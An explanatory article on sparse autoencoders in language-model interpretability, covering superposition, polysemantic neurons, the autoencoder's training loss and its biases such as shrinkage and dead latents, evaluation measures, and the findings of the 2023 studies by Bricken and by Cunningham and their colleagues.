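# Sparse autoencoders for separating features in language model activations

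## Neurons, features and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector of those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one property of the text, such as being in Korean, so that a person can tell from the few directions in use which properties the model's numbers represent. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to small language models. Both papers try to address the problem that a language model's individual units, called neurons, often do not each represent a single property.

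### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Each layer of either kind adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

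This way of describing a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It also applies within layers, because each MLP neuron adds its own term to the total, as *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) shows.

A neuron is one entry of the vector in the middle of an MLP layer. The layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get a vector the size of the residual stream. In the simplest models the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

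An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers can take it from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP layer. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons.

Whether a vector's individual coordinates are likely to mean anything depends on which of these places it comes from. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could apply an invertible matrix to a vector such as a word embedding and undo it in the weights that follow. The coordinates would be completely different, but the model's outputs would be identical. The same holds for the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of its coordinates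 to mean anything. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the layer's coordinates a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it more likely, but not certain, that a property will have its own neuron.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single property is monosemantic. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. They also cite a polysemantic neuron in the vision network Inception v1, which responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

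Polysemantic neurons undermine the most obvious way to interpret a model, which is to examine it one neuron at a time. If the neuron above has a high output, an observer learns only that the text is probably one of four things. Its outgoing weights are no easier to interpret, because they change the next-token scores in the same way whichever of the four activated it.

Judging neurons by inspecting their top examples can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked at the text examples that produce the highest values along a direction. They found coherent-looking patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron, or any other direction, represents something.

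### Two hypotheses about features

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues settle on defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admit that this is slightly circular.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on the current token, the activation is h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Another argument is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs,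 so it can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts are represented as directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. Shi and colleagues report counterexamples to the strong form in some models, including quantities that vary along a curve and concepts that take up several dimensions. Methods that look for directions can still work if only the weak form is true, but they will describe only the part of the model that represents concepts as directions.

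The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other, so when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction is slightly different from zero.

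If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Superposition would therefore explain polysemantic neurons, but it remains a hypothesis about language models. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) lists superposition and linear representation among the assumptions behind the design of sparse autoencoders.

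### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows how the storage can work. Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to record three features: Korean text, academic citations and HTTP requests. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

- Korean: (1, 0)
- citations: (−1/2, 0.866)
- HTTP: (−1/2, −0.866)

When Korean is the only active feature, the activation is (1, 0). We read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction, which gives 1 for Korean, −0.5 for citations and −0.5 for HTTP requests. The two negative values are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, this also works for citations or HTTP requests alone, and it works at any strength, so two numbers can store three features without error when only one is active at a time.

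If Korean text and a citation occur together, each at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.866), and its dot products with the three feature directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, which leaves the correct two features at half their true strength. If all three features occur at strength 1, their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation for a token with no features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

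So the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together, that is, if they are sparse. Suppose each of the three features occurs independently on 5% of tokens. Then about 13.5% of tokens carry exactly one feature, and only 0.7% carry two or more. If each feature occurred on half of all tokens, 50% of tokens would carry two or more, and the readings would be wrong half the time. Most properties of text do seem to be sparse (few tokens relate to HTTP, for example), which is much of the hypothesis's appeal.

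Shi and colleagues quantify this choice with an even smaller example. Two features, each present with probability p at strength 1, share a single number, which one feature pushes to +1 and the other to −1. If one ReLU reads the positive side and another reads the negative side, the reading fails only when both features are present. It then misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLUs, because the best purely linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

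Superposition would therefore be useful, and *Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training produces it. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features of varying importance, compressed them through a narrow layer with a matrix W, and trained the network to recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of feature strengths and b is a list of learned offsets. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

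Elhage and colleagues knew the true features because they had made them up, and they say it is unclear how much of their work carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also have possible causes other than superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions coincide with two neurons and are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and nothing is in superposition. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron, even when the network has enough neurons for every feature. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls it unclear how much the human-readable directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries support the superposition hypothesis.

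### Why a sparser model does not solve the problem

One possible solution is to train the language model so that features don't share neurons. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition by adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations, though this raised the loss. They expected that something similar would work in real networks, but with a considerable loss of performance.

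Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models with sparse activations, but changed their minds about whether this would work. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, because two features can no longer overlap in one activation, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses one neuron and four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and mutually exclusive. Each feature determines a different next token. The neuron is either on or off, so the model can make only two different predictions. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that divides its probability evenly among k tokens, one of which is correct, has a loss of ln k.

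If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss because it halves the number of possible tokens every time, while the neuron that fires only on A leaves three of the four tokens possible in three cases out of four.

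A one-neuron model greatly simplifies a language model, but much the same choice between representing one feature per neuron and mixing several arises in a layer where one neuron fires at a time and features outnumber neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models. This conclusion depends on the loss, because representing one feature per neuron can do as well as mixing several, or better, under squared error, which sparse autoencoders use when learning to reconstruct activations.

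Their argument leaves open the possibility that a model's structure affects how mixed its neurons are. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number of more sparsely connected ones without adding nonzero weights. On logical tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy. However, these were not language models, and less mixing does not mean that each neuron represents only one property.

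### What it means to disentangle features

The alternative is to leave the trained model unchanged and look for the feature directions afterwards. Disentangling, in this sense, means rewriting an activation as a sum in which each term represents one feature, with more directions available than the activation has entries. An older line of research uses the word for training image generators so that each internal coordinate controls one factor, such as lighting or rotation. Elhage and colleagues observe that this work often assumes a few important factors, whereas superposition would involve a great many rare ones.

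Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of finding axes in a cloud of data, solves a different problem. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated. PCA cannot return more directions than the activation has entries, so it cannot find three directions in a plane.

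Uncorrelated axes can still mix features. Suppose the three features of the triangle occur independently and equally often, with the same spread of strengths. The activations then vary equally in every direction, so PCA does not favor any pair of perpendicular axes. The horizontal and vertical axes, for example, are uncorrelated, but the horizontal axis is polysemantic because it has a value of 1 for Korean and −1/2 for both citations and HTTP requests.

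Sparsity is a reason to prefer the three original directions to the horizontal and vertical axes. A token whose only feature is a citation takes two terms to describe on the axes, −1/2 and 0.866, but only one with the original directions. If most tokens carry at most one feature, the three directions give the shortest description of the data, even though there are more of them.

Correlated features are harder to separate. When two features nearly always occurred together and space was short, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues merged them into one direction, their principal component. The difference between the features was lost, and no later analysis of that layer can recover it. Even for features that a layer does keep apart, the triangle example was easy because the directions were given in advance. In a language model, the directions and their number are unknown, and a method has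 to work out both from the activations.

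## How a sparse autoencoder separates features

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate vector. This vector is usually much shorter than the input, so the network learns a compressed description. Peng, Movva and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that this serves much the same purpose as PCA. In a sparse autoencoder, the intermediate vector is usually longer than the input, but training makes most of its entries zero on any one token. Each entry is a latent with its own direction in activation space, and the few latents active on a token must together reconstruct the whole activation.

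### Sparse coding before 2023

The underlying problem, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, is to find a set of directions such that each vector in a large collection is close to a sum of a few of those directions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this problem in the 1990s. They applied it to natural images in 1996, and the directions they learned resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

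Classical methods search for the best few strengths for each vector while keeping the directions fixed. They then keep those strengths and adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeat the two steps.

Olshausen later worked with Yun, Chen and colleagues to apply sparse coding to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model. They reasoned that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so the same directions should appear in several layers. One direction responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer it responded to every sense, but by layer 4 the examples that activated it most strongly all used "left" as a verb meaning "departed". A classifier that used only this direction's strength at layer 4 could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined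 measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This is a single example, but it shows that an unsupervised method can find a direction that separates two meanings of one word.

Yun and colleagues used an iterative search to find the strengths for each activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single neural network layer. Peng and colleagues cite a 2011 version for images. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed the method as a way to undo superposition in language models in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Cunningham and colleagues built on this work, and Bricken and colleagues describe their approach as similar.

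### One forward pass

Take an activation h and a sparse autoencoder with m latents. Latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, a decoder direction dᵢ and an offset sᵢ, and all the latents share a bias vector b. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, a forward pass has four steps:

1. Subtract the bias: h′ = h − b.
2. Take the dot product with each encoder direction and add the offset: eᵢ · h′ + sᵢ.
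3. Apply the ReLU to get the latent's strength: cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h′ + sᵢ).
4. Add up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, and restore the bias: ĥ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ.

The bias starts at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them, so the latents describe how an activation differs from a typical one. A negative offset acts as a threshold. If sᵢ is −0.2, latent i stays at zero until the dot product exceeds 0.2, which filters out weak interference from other features. In Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders, the offsets always came out negative.

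Training adjusts the directions, offsets and bias to minimize a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values, which here is the sum of the strengths, because the ReLU leaves none of them negative. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

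Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but it would not guide gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps, because the count stays the same when a latent falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The L1 penalty falls by the same amount for each equal step toward zero, however small the latent already is. A latent therefore ends up at exactly zero if it improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty. Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable, because some researchers average the squared error over the entries of the activation and others sum it.

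The decoder directions must have a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making fewer latents active. For example, making every decoder direction ten times longer and every latent ten times weaker would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. Both 2023 studies therefore fixed the length at 1.

### Encoder and decoder directions

Each latent has two directions, one for detecting its feature and one for rebuilding the activation. Cunningham and colleagues made the two identical, which is known as tying the weights, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the one that defines it, or very similar. Tying also halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but they saw some reductions on MLP activations.

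Bricken and colleagues let each latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, and found that they did differ after training. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of text in base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. These latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of text.

The best direction for detecting a feature depends on which other features might be confused with it, so it can differ from the feature's own direction, which is best for rebuilding the activation. For example, suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. If the encoder uses d₁ to detect the first feature, it gets a false reading of 0.5 whenever the second feature occurs alone at strength 1. If it uses e₁ = (1, −0.577) instead, the dot product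 is still 1 for the first feature but 0 for the second.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the same explanation in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. He had trained a sparse autoencoder on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two directions, or an angle of 60 degrees. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1.) With separate weights, "the direction of a latent" is therefore ambiguous, and researchers who compare directions have to specify which one they mean.

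### What the penalty selects

The triangle example from the previous section shows how the L1 penalty favors some explanations of an activation over others. The three feature directions were (1, 0) for Korean text, (−1/2, 0.866) for citations and (−1/2, −0.866) for HTTP requests. If Korean text and a citation occur together, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.866).

The code (1, 1, 0) reproduces this activation, with Korean at 1, citations at 1 and HTTP requests at 0. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Any code of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t of zero or more, such as (2, 2, 1), therefore has the same squared error. The L1 norm of these codes is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so with the L1 penalty added, (1, 1, 0) has the lowest loss among them.

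This depends on the strengths being non-negative. The activation also equals −1 times the HTTP direction, so the code (0, 0, −1) reproduces it with an L1 norm of 1. If latents could be negative, the penalty would favor this code, which represents "negative HTTP requests". The penalty also gives the wrong answer if all three features occur at strength 1, because their directions cancel, and the code with the lowest L1 norm for the resulting zero activation has no active latents.

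Finding the code with the smallest L1 norm requires a search, but a sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass. If its encoder uses the three true directions, with no bias or offsets, this pass is the same ReLU reading as in the previous section. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the right latents are active, but at half their true strength.

An iterative method can correct this by subtracting each measured feature from the activation and measuring again. It first subtracts 0.5 times the Korean direction, leaving (0, 0.866). The dot product of this remainder with the citation direction is 0.75, so it then subtracts 0.75 times the citation direction. Measuring Korean again gives another 0.375, which raises its total strength to 0.875. Further rounds bring both strengths as close to 1 as desired.

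No other choice of encoder directions and offsets would let a single pass get every case right, even if every feature had strength 0 or 1. The Korean latent would have to equal 1 for Korean alone, for Korean with a citation and for Korean with an HTTP request. Adding either of the other features must not change this value, so the latent's encoder direction must have a dot product of zero with both of their directions. But the three feature directions sum to zero, so the encoder direction's dot product with the Korean direction would also be zero, and the latent could not detect Korean. The triangle is an extreme case because its directions overlap so much. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, and a single pass can come much closer to the right answer.

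### Shrinkage

The penalty also distorts the strengths of latents that are correctly active. Suppose the autoencoder has perfectly learned the decoder direction for a single feature of strength 1. If the latent has strength c, the squared error is (1 − c)² and the penalty is λc. Their sum is smallest when its derivative, −2(1 − c) + λ, is zero, which happens at c = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9, even though 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

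For a feature of true strength g, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, or zero if g is less than λ/2. Each strength falls by the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share. At λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.3 falls to 0.2, and one of strength 0.1 falls to zero. This amount can change when features overlap. In the triangle with Korean text and a citation both active, the best code is (1 − λ, 1 − λ, 0), so each strength falls by λ, twice as much as it would if the feature were active alone.

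This effect is called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several biases that the L1 penalty introduces. Shrinkage was one reason that later variants, such as gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are.

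### Why use an autoencoder?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing the autoencoder. They give two main reasons for using its single pass, even though iterative methods may find better codes.

One advantage of a sparse autoencoder over classical methods is that it can handle larger datasets. It processes activations in small batches, with two matrix multiplications per batch, whereas a classical method needs a separate search for every activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 8 billion activations for training because a model trained on varied text was expected to have many rare features. A feature that occurs on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in that many activations, but only about ten times in 10 million.

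The other reason is that a classical method might be "too strong". Finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A powerful search might extract information that is present in the activation but that the language model could never use, because its own layers are fairly simple. A sparse autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be closer to the model's own.

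The second argument is less secure than the first, because Bricken and colleagues raise it as a concern but did not measure it. A language model also has many layers in which to refine a reading, while the autoencoder has one, so the autoencoder may miss features that the model uses.

### When the true directions can be recovered

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, whether a method can recover those directions depends mainly on how many features are active at once, how much their directions overlap and how much data there is.

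A standard theorem addresses the easier half of the problem, which is finding the strengths when the directions are already known. Suppose all the directions have length 1 and no two of them have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value. If fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features are active, then the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces the activation exactly is the true one. For μ = 0.1, the guarantee holds for up to five active features. For the triangle, μ is 0.5 and the guarantee holds for only one active feature, although the non-negative code above was also correct for two.

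To learn the directions as well, the autoencoder needs data in which the features occur in different combinations. In the triangle, tokens with only one feature lie along three rays from the origin, which would be easy to see with enough tokens. If Korean text and citations always occurred together at equal strength, their two rays would be replaced by a single ray through (0.5, 0.866). One latent pointing along that ray needs a strength of 1 to reproduce such a token, while two separate latents need a total of 2, so merging the features would give a lower loss. Absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over part of the role of a more general one, happens partly for a similar reason.

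Researchers at Conjecture tested how well sparse autoencoders recover features using artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They drew twice as many random directions as the data had dimensions and generated each data point from a few of them. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and made their occurrences correlated. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned direction, and averaged the results.

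The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. It worked for λ from about 0.03 to 0.3 and with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true number of features. When λ was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions, so good reconstruction does not show that it has recovered the true ones.

Conjecture applied the method to a small six-layer language model, but the results differed so much from those on artificial data that the researchers wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, or knows how many there are. Some features may not be directions, and others may occur together too often to separate.

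Cunningham and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that activations have a single correct decomposition. If activations were made from a definite set of features, the curve of accuracy against the number of active latents might bend at the point where every feature has a latent and more latents add little. They varied the L1 coefficient and saw only a smooth trade-off. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, though they said that many more experiments would be needed to confirm it.

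### Testing whether activations are sparse sums

A sparse autoencoder returns a sparse code even for data with no sparse structure. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested whether language model activations have such structure. They used an iterative sparse coding algorithm instead of an autoencoder, and looked for a measure of how many features a typical activation contains.

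On artificial data, counting the nonzero strengths overestimated the number of active features and could not reliably distinguish sparse sums from data with occasional very large values. A better measure was the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. Three features with strengths 1, 1 and 0.5 give 2.5, so weak features count for less. Deng and colleagues mostly used a variant called the normalized loss, which also penalizes whatever the code fails to reconstruct.

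On artificial sparse data, the normalized loss closely matched the true number of features up to about 20, counting weak features as fractions. It was clearly higher for three kinds of data that are not sparse sums: Gaussian noise, a distribution with more extreme lengths, and vectors of random signs.

Deng and colleagues then measured the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, of several small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. All the embeddings had a much lower normalized loss than Gaussian noise, and their codes explained more than 90% of the variance. In four BERT models, every later layer was also sparse by this measure. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, and the middle layers were less sparse than the last ones.

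Some of the directions were also interpretable. The three strongest components of GPT-2's embedding for "season" had top examples related to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time. By contrast, the tokens nearest to the full "season" embedding mixed several of these meanings.

The results support the idea that sparse sums approximate these activations well, but Gaussian noise that varies equally in every direction is an easy baseline to beat. Embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone could lower the normalized loss. Even in the artificial tests, performance could get worse when the features greatly outnumbered the dimensions, because the data then began to look Gaussian. A low loss also shows only that some sparse description exists, and a different dictionary might describe the same activations equally well.

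### Dead latents

Training can leave some latents permanently inactive. If a latent is zero on every token, a small change to its encoder direction usually leaves it at zero. The loss doesn't change, so gradient descent doesn't update the latent. Such latents are called dead, and they make the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size.

How often latents die depends on the activations. On the residual stream, with the right L1 coefficient, Cunningham and colleagues could train dictionaries with at least four times as many latents as dimensions before latents began to die. On MLP layers, when a dictionary had twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to study. They attribute this to the neurons' activation function, which leaves much of the space unused, so a latent can easily get stuck pointing where there are no activations.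 Giving the encoder and decoder separate weights kept more latents alive.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they identified every latent that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one at random for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored badly reconstructed activations. They then pointed the latent's decoder and encoder directions toward the chosen activation, scaling the encoder direction to a fifth of the average length among living latents. The short encoder direction made the latent respond weakly at first, which limited how much it disrupted the others.

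Resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that seemed interpretable, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail. Even with resampling, 168 of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely were active on none of 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved unusually in other ways. Almost none of these very rarely active latents were interpretable, in this run or in others, and the researchers consider them an artifact of training.

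Nanda's replication had no dead latents, but more than half of the latents in his dictionary were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Counting only dead latents can therefore miss a large part of the dictionary that isn't useful.

### Measuring the result

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how few latents it uses and how much of the activation it preserves.

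L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so an autoencoder whose latents are always zero has the best possible L0. L0 counts a latent of strength 0.01 the same as one of strength 10, and it does not measure whether the right latents are active.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions reproduce. For activations h, reconstructions ĥ and average activation h̄, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² to the mean of ‖h − h̄‖². An autoencoder can easily maximize it without learning anything. For 512-entry activations, a dictionary of 1,024 latents could use one latent for the positive part of each entry and another for the negative part. The reconstruction would be perfect, but about 512 latents would be active on every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original entries. Explained variance is therefore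 hard to interpret without L0, the average number of latents active per token.

Explained variance is also insensitive to shrinkage, because it squares the errors. If every reconstruction lies in the right direction from the average activation but is 10% too close to it, explained variance is still 99%. Explained variance also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much that direction affects the model's predictions.

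To address this last problem, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and a model that always gave equal probability to 40 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 40. The reconstruction had therefore lost information the model was using, which limits what anyone can conclude from the latents alone.

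Other researchers report the share of the loss recovered. If L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ its loss with the layer's activations set to zero, the share is (L₀ − Lₛ)/(L₀ − L). Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. They caution that setting the activations to zero may be an especially bad baseline, which would inflate the percentages. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP layer from scratch. An average over all tokens can also hide large errors on rare kinds of text.

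None of these measures establishes that the latents correspond to anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify a good dictionary. They tried one based on the total information needed to describe the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used several measures together and inspected the latents by hand.

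## What the two studies of 2023 found

The two studies partly fill each other's gaps. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of models with several layers, and relied on automated scores to judge their latents. Bricken and colleagues worked on the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They examined a few latents closely, then rated random samples to see whether the rest were as good.

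### Dictionaries for two Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and saved the activations from one layer at a time. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. The autoencoders had between half and eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, or 256 to 4,096 latents for the 512 entries in Pythia-70M.

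Cunningham and colleagues needed a measure of interpretability that a computer could calculate, because nobody could read examples for every latent in dozens of such dictionaries.

### Automated interpretability scoring

Both studies used a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which had produced a written explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. One language model writes an explanation of a neuron, and another uses only that explanation to predict where the neuron is active. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be accurate.

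Cunningham and colleagues applied it to a latent as follows:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's strength on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest strengths. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the strengths, and ask it to explain when the latent is active.
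3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the strength on every token of ten other fragments, five that activate the latent strongly and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the latent, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it. The paper lists the first five latents in its dictionary for layer 1 of the residual stream. Their order is arbitrary, so they are a fair but very small sample. GPT-4's explanation that one latent responds to the letter W and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. The explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the latent. The five scores average about 0.31.

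Step 3 mixes strongly activating fragments with random ones as a compromise. Random text alone would be a better test, but ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and most latents activate so rarely that a random sample this small would hardly ever include a strong activation. Adding strongly activating fragments solves this problem but makes the test easier. Suppose a latent responds most strongly to Korean text and more weakly to academic citations. Its top fragments are all Korean, so GPT-4 explains it as a Korean latent. The five strongly activating test fragments are Korean too, and the five random ones probably contain no citations, so the explanation scores well even though the latent is polysemantic.

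A high score also has a narrow meaning. OpenAI pointed out that the explanations describe only a correlation with the input text, so they could fail on unusual text, and that they leave out the neuron's effects on later layers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether each neuron in these GPT-2 explanations was active on all the inputs that fit its explanation and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's value changed the model's behavior as the explanation implied. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing their neurons had little or none of the implied effect. The study covered neurons, not latents, but explanations of any direction scored this way could have the same weaknesses.

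### Latents compared with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with the individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds directions along which the distribution of activations differs as much as possible from a bell curve. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong has this kind of distribution, so ICA and sparse autoencoders search for similar directions. Standard ICA, like principal component analysis, cannot return more directions than the activation has entries.

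The researchers scored 150 directions of each kind, using a dictionary with twice as many latents as the activation has entries. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any of the four alternatives, but their advantage shrank from layer to layer. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the best alternative, and in the final layer they scored barely better than the other methods.

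The decline has at least two possible explanations. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may be less accurate there. Later latents may represent more complex properties, and their effect on the next token often explains them best, but GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them. Language models of the time also had trouble detecting patterns that depended on the previous or next token. The results could not distinguish between these explanations.

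The coordinates of the residual stream are a weak baseline, because they are not a privileged basis, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. The comparison with MLP neurons is more informative; many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead.

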